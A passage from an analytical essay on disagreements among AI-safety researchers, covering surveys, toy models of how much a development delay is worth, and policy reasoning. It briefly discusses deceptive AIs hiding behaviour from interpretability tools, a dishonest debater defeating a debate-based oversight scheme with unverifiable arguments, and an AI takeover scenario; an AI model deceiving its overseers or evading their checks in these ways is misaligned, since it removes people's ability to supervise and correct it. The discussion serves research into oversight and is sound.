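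The differences look larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than people. Among those who knew the term fairly well, 15% (only three or four people) thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reverse is at least as plausible, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. In an experiment within his survey, he randomly assigned participants one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and one was a news story that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is a weak test of his suggestion, because reading one passage is very different from spending years in a field, and only 87 people reached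 the last part of the survey. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

### One answer for opposite reasons

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all beings able to suffer, ran more recent polls. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (June 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether robust alignment requires developers to intervene during pretraining. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, objected that he expected no current alignment approach to work, and that a method that did would be completely different.

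Brazilek replied that people should disagree with the statement if they thought a new paradigm was necessary or if they thought later training was enough. An optimist about present methods would therefore give the same answer as someone who thought nearly all of those methods would fail, so the vote totals don't show how pessimistic the voters are.

The group asked a second set of questions at the end of July in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026). The results appear in CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*. Forum users cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, an average of 96 per statement, and a panel of 14 researchers separately answered all but one of the statements. In one result that directly concerns technical pessimism, 84% of the public votes agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that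 inspect a model's internal workings. The panel was nearly neutral, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, and some members said the answer depended on how strongly training pushed a model to hide.

The panel's votes don't show that experts are more hopeful than the public about inspecting models. Howie Lempel, a commenter, pointed out that about five of the 14 panel members worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible feelings of AIs, and that at least two others focused on suffering. CaML agreed that the panel leaned that way. It also could not tell whether people who voted in the middle of the scale had a balanced view or no idea.

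Another reader found the statements so vague that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how the terms were defined. CaML accepted that its questions needed to be more precise but worried that longer ones would attract fewer votes. Because CaML reports averages for one statement at a time, readers can't tell from the polls which beliefs the same people hold together.

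### How much depends on who answers

An older survey better shows how far groups within the field can differ. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He contacted MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI directly, and reached people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres through colleagues there.

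Respondents gave a median probability of 20% that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median was 30% for the same loss happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted, but answers varied greatly by employer.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
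| No employer given | 45% | 35% |
| All who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |

Five respondents said they worked at MIRI. Excluding them would have lowered the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, so the choice of whom to invite could noticeably change the result, even if it affected only a few people.

Another survey from the same period had 75 respondents, some from the same organisations. Its median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was only 10%, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the figure. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. The format may have mattered too, because respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought knowing he worked at MIRI might also have influenced some of his own respondents.

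His two questions also provide rare evidence of how people separate research from its use. One respondent put the risk from too little research at 26% and the risk from AI not doing what people wanted at 66%. This person thought that somebody might solve alignment but the developer might not use the solution, that safety might be too great a disadvantage in a competitive race, or that alignment might be impossible. A single risk estimate would have hidden these reasons, only some of which more research could fix.

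Before the survey, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk from insufficient research above 10%. Among respondents from those organisations who worked on technical safety or strategy, 11 of 19 (58%) did. AE Studio's respondents also misjudged their colleagues, wrongly thinking that they expected AGI within five years. People who adjust their views towards those of their colleagues, as Demski admitted he did, may be adjusting towards a consensus that does not exist.

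Commenters raised the same problem about invitations to the 2026 summit. One argued that the organisers had mostly invited people close to a single intellectual circle, which he guessed accounted for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the guest list was selected this way, because the event was about existential risk. Memos by prominent members of the circle had also recommended more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and the survey then found strong support for such work. The organiser replied that attendees themselves had voted for many of the memos, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them, which weakens the claim that the memos changed people's minds.

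Another commenter objected that the event's subject did not explain the selection of attendees, because other groups also say they care about existential risk. The commenter named five groups: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AIs and institutions, and people around Anthropic. One attendee thought that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The field plausibly consists of groups with shared views, and Bensinger's figures support this for MIRI, but none of these surveys tested whether the other groups differ.

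If the idea is right, 59 answers contain less information than 59 independent judgements. For example, if the summit's answers contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the 95% interval for the correlation between timelines and risk would widen to roughly −0.62 to 0.22. A correlation could also come entirely from differences between groups, for instance if one circle happened to teach its members to expect both short timelines and high risk.

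Selection begins before survey invitations go out, when people decide whether to enter the field. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety, unless they also think alignment is exceptionally hard. In an invented population of 400 people, timelines and views on alignment are unrelated. Only one in ten of the people who have long timelines and are optimistic about alignment enters the field, while everyone else does.

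| People who enter the field | Think alignment is hard | Think it is easy | Share who think it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Long timelines | 100 | 10 | 91% |

Within the field, people with long timelines would be much more pessimistic than those with short ones, although the two beliefs were unrelated in the whole population. This kind of selection works against the negative correlation among the summit's attendees, so the link between short timelines and worry could be stronger outside the field than inside it. It could also make Benson-Tilsen's combination of long timelines and deep pessimism look typical of people with long timelines, because most of those who are not worried would be working on something else.

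## Whether the positions are consistent

The table below compares the seven cases, with separate rows where people within a case hold different views. A dash means the question plays little part in that person's argument.

| | Alignment | Timelines | Takeoff | Paradigm | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | May take generations | Probably under two decades | Fast (Yudkowsky) | Today's may be enough | International halt |
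| Christiano | Nobody knows how hard | Superintelligence possible within a year | Gradual, but over in a few years | Today's, improving steadily | Limits won through ordinary politics |
| Byrnes | Unsolved; P(doom) 90% | 5 to 25 years | Very fast | A new, brain-like one | Wants delay, expects little of it |
| Benson-Tilsen | Too hard for people now alive | Median about 2075 | – | Several ideas missing | Pause, then enhanced humans |
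| Kokotajlo | Solvable with enough time | AI research automated by about 2028 | Fast unless slowed | Today's, or one that AI finds | Ten-year slowdown |
| Garriga-Alonso | Mostly solved | – | 5 to 20 years | Language models | No position on a pause |
| Dalrymple | Extinction risk 5 to 8% | – | Would let AI improve itself faster | Language models | Against a pause |
| Leike and Hubinger | Good so far, hardest part ahead | Little time left | AI already speeds up research | Language models with more reinforcement learning | More alignment research |
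| Amodei | Achievable with care | A year or two to AI that builds its successor | Accelerating | Today's | Slower, supervised development |

A researcher's beliefs may contradict one another, or they may be compatible but fail to support the policy the researcher favors.

### Compatible beliefs, different policies

No row in the table contains a contradiction, because the columns mostly concern different facts. For example, someone can consistently believe that superintelligence is 50 years away and that alignment will take 100. They would contradict themselves if they were sure that superintelligence will come in five years, that alignment will take 30, that no government will intervene and that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, yet gave a P(doom) of 10%. Nobody in the table believes anything like that. But this is a low standard, since consistent beliefs can still be false.

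People's policy views depend on more than their technical beliefs, including on how they expect other countries to behave. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if both go slowly. Racing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival races, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival goes slowly. A leader who came to expect the rival to go slowly could switch from racing to signing a treaty without learning anything new about alignment. Carlsmith warns that real leaders may not believe in the risk at all, in which case they might race whatever their rivals did.

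People also need a view about whose interests count. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from MIRI, compares several courses that governments might take. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except building an off switch and halting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different conclusion by counting only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence able to cure ageing would give them about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, then building it immediately increases their life expectancy when

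(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom's more detailed models usually favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full use. He leaves future generations out of the paper, but notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations counted. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the paper's support for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances. Two people who both put the risk at 50% could disagree completely about a halt if only one of them gives weight to people not yet born.

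### How much a delay is worth

A small model can show how the value of a delay depends on beliefs about alignment. In the terms used earlier, superintelligence arrives in *T* years and governments can delay it by *D*. Suppose it is safe only if researchers have solved alignment by then. Suppose also that researchers have the same chance of finding the solution in every year, so that the time they need follows an exponential distribution. If the median of that distribution is *m*, the chance that alignment is still unsolved after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). The delay makes the difference only if the solution comes after year *T* but before year *T* + *D*, which has a probability of

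2^(−*T*/*m*) − 2^(−(*T*+*D*)/*m*).

The results for *T* = 8 and *D* = 10, rounded separately in each column, are:

| Median years alignment needs (*m*) | Unsolved without the delay | Unsolved with it | Chance that the delay saves humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 2% | 14% |
| 8.5 | 52% | 23% | 29% |
| 15 | 69% | 44% | 26% |
| 30 | 83% | 66% | 17% |
| 100 | 95% | 88% | 6% |

The optimist in the top row gains little from the delay because the research would probably have finished anyway. The extreme pessimist in the bottom row gains even less because the research will probably still be unfinished when the delay ends. The delay is worth most to moderate pessimists such as Kokotajlo. Bostrom finds a similar pattern in a model that also counts the people who die of ordinary causes during the wait. He recommends the longest delays when safety research makes fairly slow but real progress.

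Short timelines do strengthen the case for a delay of fixed length, as one would naively expect. With *T* = 3, the same ten years could be worth as much as 50 percentage points, depending on *m*. With *T* = 50 they are worth 7 at most. But long timelines need not reassure anyone. If *m* is 100 and superintelligence is 50 years away, the chance that alignment is still unsolved when it arrives is

2^(−50/100) ≈ 71%.

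Carlsmith thinks technical research is well worth doing even for those who expect alignment to be difficult, whereas some campaigners for a halt think the field should largely abandon it. The model supports Carlsmith's view. Suppose that better funding doubled the speed of alignment research, which would halve *m*. For an extreme pessimist who starts with *m* = 100 and *T* = 8, this lowers the chance of failure by 5 percentage points, the ten-year delay lowers it by 6, and the two together lower it by 17. For an optimist who starts with *m* = 3, the figures are 13, 14 and 16. The optimist therefore gets most of the combined benefit from either measure alone, while the extreme pessimist needs both.

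The model leaves out a lot. If alignment depends on ideas that people must find in sequence, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, the first years of a delay might achieve almost nothing. If AI can do most of the research later, as Kokotajlo hopes, the last years are worth far more than the first. The model also requires a known value of *m*. Someone who thought 3, 15 and 100 equally likely would average the three results and value the delay at about 15 points.

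A delay could also help before anyone solves alignment. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that the training methods that work for alignment may be 2 to 10 times slower than those that don't. Companies in a close race could not spare the time, so even a pause of a few months might let them use safer methods they already have. Kokotajlo argues more broadly in Axios' *First look* (2026) that later superintelligence gives society more time to deal with its other problems too. But a delay may also do harm that the model does not include. Besides the overhang of chips, Carlsmith worries that international limits would concentrate power over AI and that badly designed ones would give authoritarian governments an advantage.

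### Why extreme pessimists still want a halt

A ten-year delay is worth only 6 points to an extreme pessimist, but MIRI and Benson-Tilsen campaign hard for a much longer one. A halt that lasted until researchers had solved alignment would be worth 95 points to someone at *m* = 100, more than to anyone else in the table.

However, governments cannot guarantee that an agreement will last that long. Suppose it has the same chance of collapsing every year, with a median life of *L* years, and that superintelligence follows at once if it collapses after year *T*. If the countdown starts in year *T*, the value of the agreement is

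2^(−*T*/*m*) × *L*/(*L* + *m*).

With *L* = 20 and *T* = 8, the gain is 14 points at *m* = 3, 39 at *m* = 15 and 16 at *m* = 100. The moderate pessimists again gain the most. The most pessimistic gain less than they do because a treaty with a median life of 20 years usually ends before research that needs a century is finished.

Human enhancement would change this result. To use invented numbers, suppose that enhanced researchers start work in 30 years and reduce the median time for solving alignment from 100 years to 10. If a halt lasts 50 years, superintelligence arrives in year 58, and the chance that alignment is still unsolved is

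2^(−30/100) × 2^(−28/10) ≈ 12%.

Without enhancement the figure would be 67%, and with neither enhancement nor a halt it would be 95%. A ten-year slowdown would end 12 years before the enhanced researchers started work. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen can therefore consistently think that a decade of delay is nearly useless and that half a century is worth fighting for. But their plan depends on an agreement that lasts for generations and a technology that does not exist yet.

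Extreme pessimists also have less to lose by waiting. Superintelligence might protect people from other threats, such as nuclear and biological weapons, and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs this benefit against the danger of using it too early. In the model above, waiting from year 8 to year 9 raises the chance that alignment is ready from 5.39% to 6.05% for the extreme pessimist, and from 84.3% to 87.5% for the optimist. Suppose that both care only about whether humanity survives, and that an aligned superintelligence would end the other threats. The pessimist should then accept the extra year if the risk of some other extinction-level disaster during it is below

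1 − 5.39/6.05 ≈ 11%,

while the optimist should accept it only if that risk is below about 4%. So the extreme pessimist gains fewer points from the year but should be willing to take more risk to get it.

### Limits on computation that algorithms may escape

MIRI and Kokotajlo both want governments to limit computation, although they know that better algorithms let developers do more with less of it. Critics can fairly ask what use a limit is if even its supporters expect developers to get around it.

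The answer depends on how long that takes. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a hundredfold margin would last from just over one year to just over four years. Researchers also need computers to test new algorithms, so the limit should slow their progress. If it halved the rate on a logarithmic scale, both periods would double.

Someone can consistently support a limit that gains a few years. The objection is much stronger against someone who thinks alignment will take decades, which is why MIRI's position depends so heavily on its proposed ban on research.

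Plan A has a different weakness, because it would make companies publish their algorithms, which helps discoveries spread. Companies would have less reason to look for better algorithms if they couldn't keep the advantage to themselves, but openness does not stop discovery. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built their businesses on it. One published method that ran on modest hardware could defeat the limit everywhere at once. Inspectors would see the dangerous stage coming if Greenblatt is right that the first version would need a large cluster, but not if Byrnes is right about the graphics card.

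### Halting language models that may be harmless

Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI companies' current work will lead to AGI, but still wants them to stop. Byrnes thinks campaigns to stop this work may do harm by pushing money and talent towards researchers looking for something more dangerous.

Whether such a halt makes sense depends on how strong the doubt is. To use invented numbers, let *p* be the chance that language models lead to superintelligence. Suppose that a halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by 30 points if they do, and raise it by 2 points if they don't, because a successor would arrive sooner. The halt reduces the total risk if

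30*p* > 2(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* > 6.25%.

Someone who gives language models a 10% chance can therefore support the halt while thinking it will probably prove unnecessary. Someone who gives them 2% should oppose it unless it also covers the search for a successor. Benson-Tilsen avoids this problem because he wants all work towards AGI to stop.

Having fewer chips would also help if a new kind of AI arrived. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that an AI could wipe people out and then run the world by itself after very little preparation. He finds this much more plausible if there are already enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies. He doesn't consider this argument essential to his pessimism, but it means limiting chip production could make a takeover harder even if training needed only ten chips. On his assumptions, the case for limiting chip production is therefore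 somewhat stronger than the case for limiting training runs.

### Certainty about an AI that nobody has invented

It is harder to justify being sure that an unknown future kind of AI will be difficult to align. The best argument for being sure is that MIRI's reasoning applies to any AI that can finish long projects, whether or not it is a language model. Byrnes's claim is narrower because it is about a particular design.

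The best argument against it is that learning about the world includes learning about human values. segyges's *Against Doom and Pause AI* quotes a claim that values are fairly simple, and that a general learner picks them up with almost no extra effort because people discuss them so much. This could be true of many AI designs besides language models. Byrnes would answer that an AI can learn what people want without wanting it too. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side can test its argument on the AI in question.

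A chain of plausible steps also produces less confidence than one might think. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next kind of AI will get its abilities from reinforcement learning and planning. Give it a 90% chance of being ruthless by default if so, and a 50% chance if not. Suppose also that researchers have a 15% chance of finding a remedy in time. The chance of a ruthless superintelligence is then

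(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) × 0.85 ≈ 70%.

A person must be nearly certain of every step of the argument to put the risk above 90%. A 70% risk is enough to justify a large research effort, so someone who became less certain could still support the same policy.

Anyone who expects a new paradigm should also treat the good and bad behaviour of today's models as equally weak evidence about superintelligence. Byrnes is mostly consistent about this, because he argues from the brain and from older game-playing programs. A campaigner who dismisses a model's good test results on these grounds cannot consistently present the attack on Hugging Face as a preview of superintelligence. The attack is better evidence about how carefully companies supervise their systems, which may not change when the paradigm does.

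### Why logically separate beliefs go together

A person could combine almost any answers to these questions, but some answers often come together. Irving described the same pattern in politics when he told 80,000 Hours that someone who knows your view on one issue can predict your views on many others, although the issues ought to be separate.

These beliefs may have a common cause, such as how a person thinks intelligence works. Byrnes traces most of his disagreement with other researchers to his belief that intelligence has a simple core that language models lack. If that is true, training could be cheap, thousands of groups could do it, takeoff could be sudden and governments would have little to control. Someone who thinks intelligence is a large collection of separate skills will tend to expect the opposite on each point. This explains views on paradigm and takeoff well, but views on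 policy less well. Yudkowsky shares much of Byrnes's view of intelligence but campaigns for a treaty that Byrnes thinks governments won't adopt.

Social influence is another explanation. Demski admitted that his timelines depended on whom he had last talked to. Groups can also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. Irving suspects that AI companies have an "evaporative cooling" effect, in which people who distrust the companies' methods leave. A hypothetical company might have 50 safety researchers who trust that good behaviour will carry over to superintelligence and 50 who doubt it. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 39 and 16 remain after five years. The first group's share has risen from 50% to 70%, and an outsider might think that evidence had persuaded people.

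People may also believe what suits them. Irving says none of the companies' chief executives want to hear the case for slowing down without the others. He grants that their view that everyone must slow down together has some merit, but calls it a very convenient argument. Pessimists have motives too, since a person who has spent 20 years warning of a disaster would find it painful to conclude that it was never likely, and organisations that work on a danger need donors who believe in it.

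One old disagreement gives some evidence on which explanation matters more. Irving and Amodei worked together at OpenAI, and in 2018 or 2019 they sketched their positions on a blackboard. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and then made it bigger, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected a sharp change beyond human level, where none of the training data would apply. They still disagree in much the same way. Anthropic did not exist then, so Amodei's interest in its success cannot have caused his original view. (His view may have helped to cause Anthropic.)

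Irving's later experience strengthened his doubts. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism when answering factual questions but would write horribly racist poems. His interviewer pointed out that a more capable model might not make that mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve, but thought companies were relying on it too much.

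This is only one pair of people, but it suggests that someone's basic picture of how AI learns, partly shaped by experience, can last for years and through several job changes. Social influence seems to better explain the exact dates and probabilities people give, since few can work these out for themselves. Motives are most suspect when someone says who should slow down and when, because revenue and careers depend directly on the answer.

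### When technical results should change policy

If people's pictures of intelligence are this stable, argument alone may not settle much, and technical results may do better. Irving has co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to produce such results. In its launch post, Resolution says it will look for both methods that work and obstacles that show alignment is hard. It gives the second aim as a reason to stay independent of the AI companies: "We might need to yell". The charitable funder Coefficient Giving is backing both aims, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on hiring and how much computing power the group needs.

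Researchers have already found an obstacle of this kind. One plan for supervising AIs that know more than people do is to have two of them debate while a person judges. The plan works only if the honest debater can expose the other's mistakes. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with human debaters, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that other methods that use AIs to help people supervise AIs could well have the same problem. Companies can't easily test this on today's models, whose debates become incoherent after a few exchanges.

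Reed says such a result could justify slowing down, moving resources to other methods, and ruling out an unsafe training procedure. Only the last follows fairly directly. A proof that one method fails does not show that every method will, and Resolution concedes that its proofs will concern toy versions of the problem.

A rough calculation shows how far such evidence should move a government. Suppose it begins with a 40% belief that the companies' approach would fail on a superintelligence. A thorough search for obstacles in toy models might find one 80% of the time if the approach would fail, and 40% of the time if it would work. After the search finds one, the government's belief should be

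(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 57%.

Suppose researchers look for the same fault in a company's own models, and that they would find it 60% of the time if the approach would fail but 10% of the time if it would work. Finding it would raise the probability of failure from the original 40% to 80%. That result would be a much better basis for a costly policy, so it matters whether companies let outsiders repeat such experiments on their systems.

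The same arithmetic limits what pessimists can claim. If the thorough search in toy models found no obstacle, the government's belief should fall from 40% to about 18%. A group that planned to publicise every obstacle and ignore every failure to find one would be campaigning, even if it called its work research. Resolution could guard against this by announcing in advance which results would count in the companies' favour.

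How much proof a government needs also depends on who has to provide it. Irving wants development to slow down now, before his group has proved anything. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards, at least as demanding as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Under such a rule, an unsolved flaw in a company's own method would be enough to refuse permission, even if alignment in general turned out to be easy.
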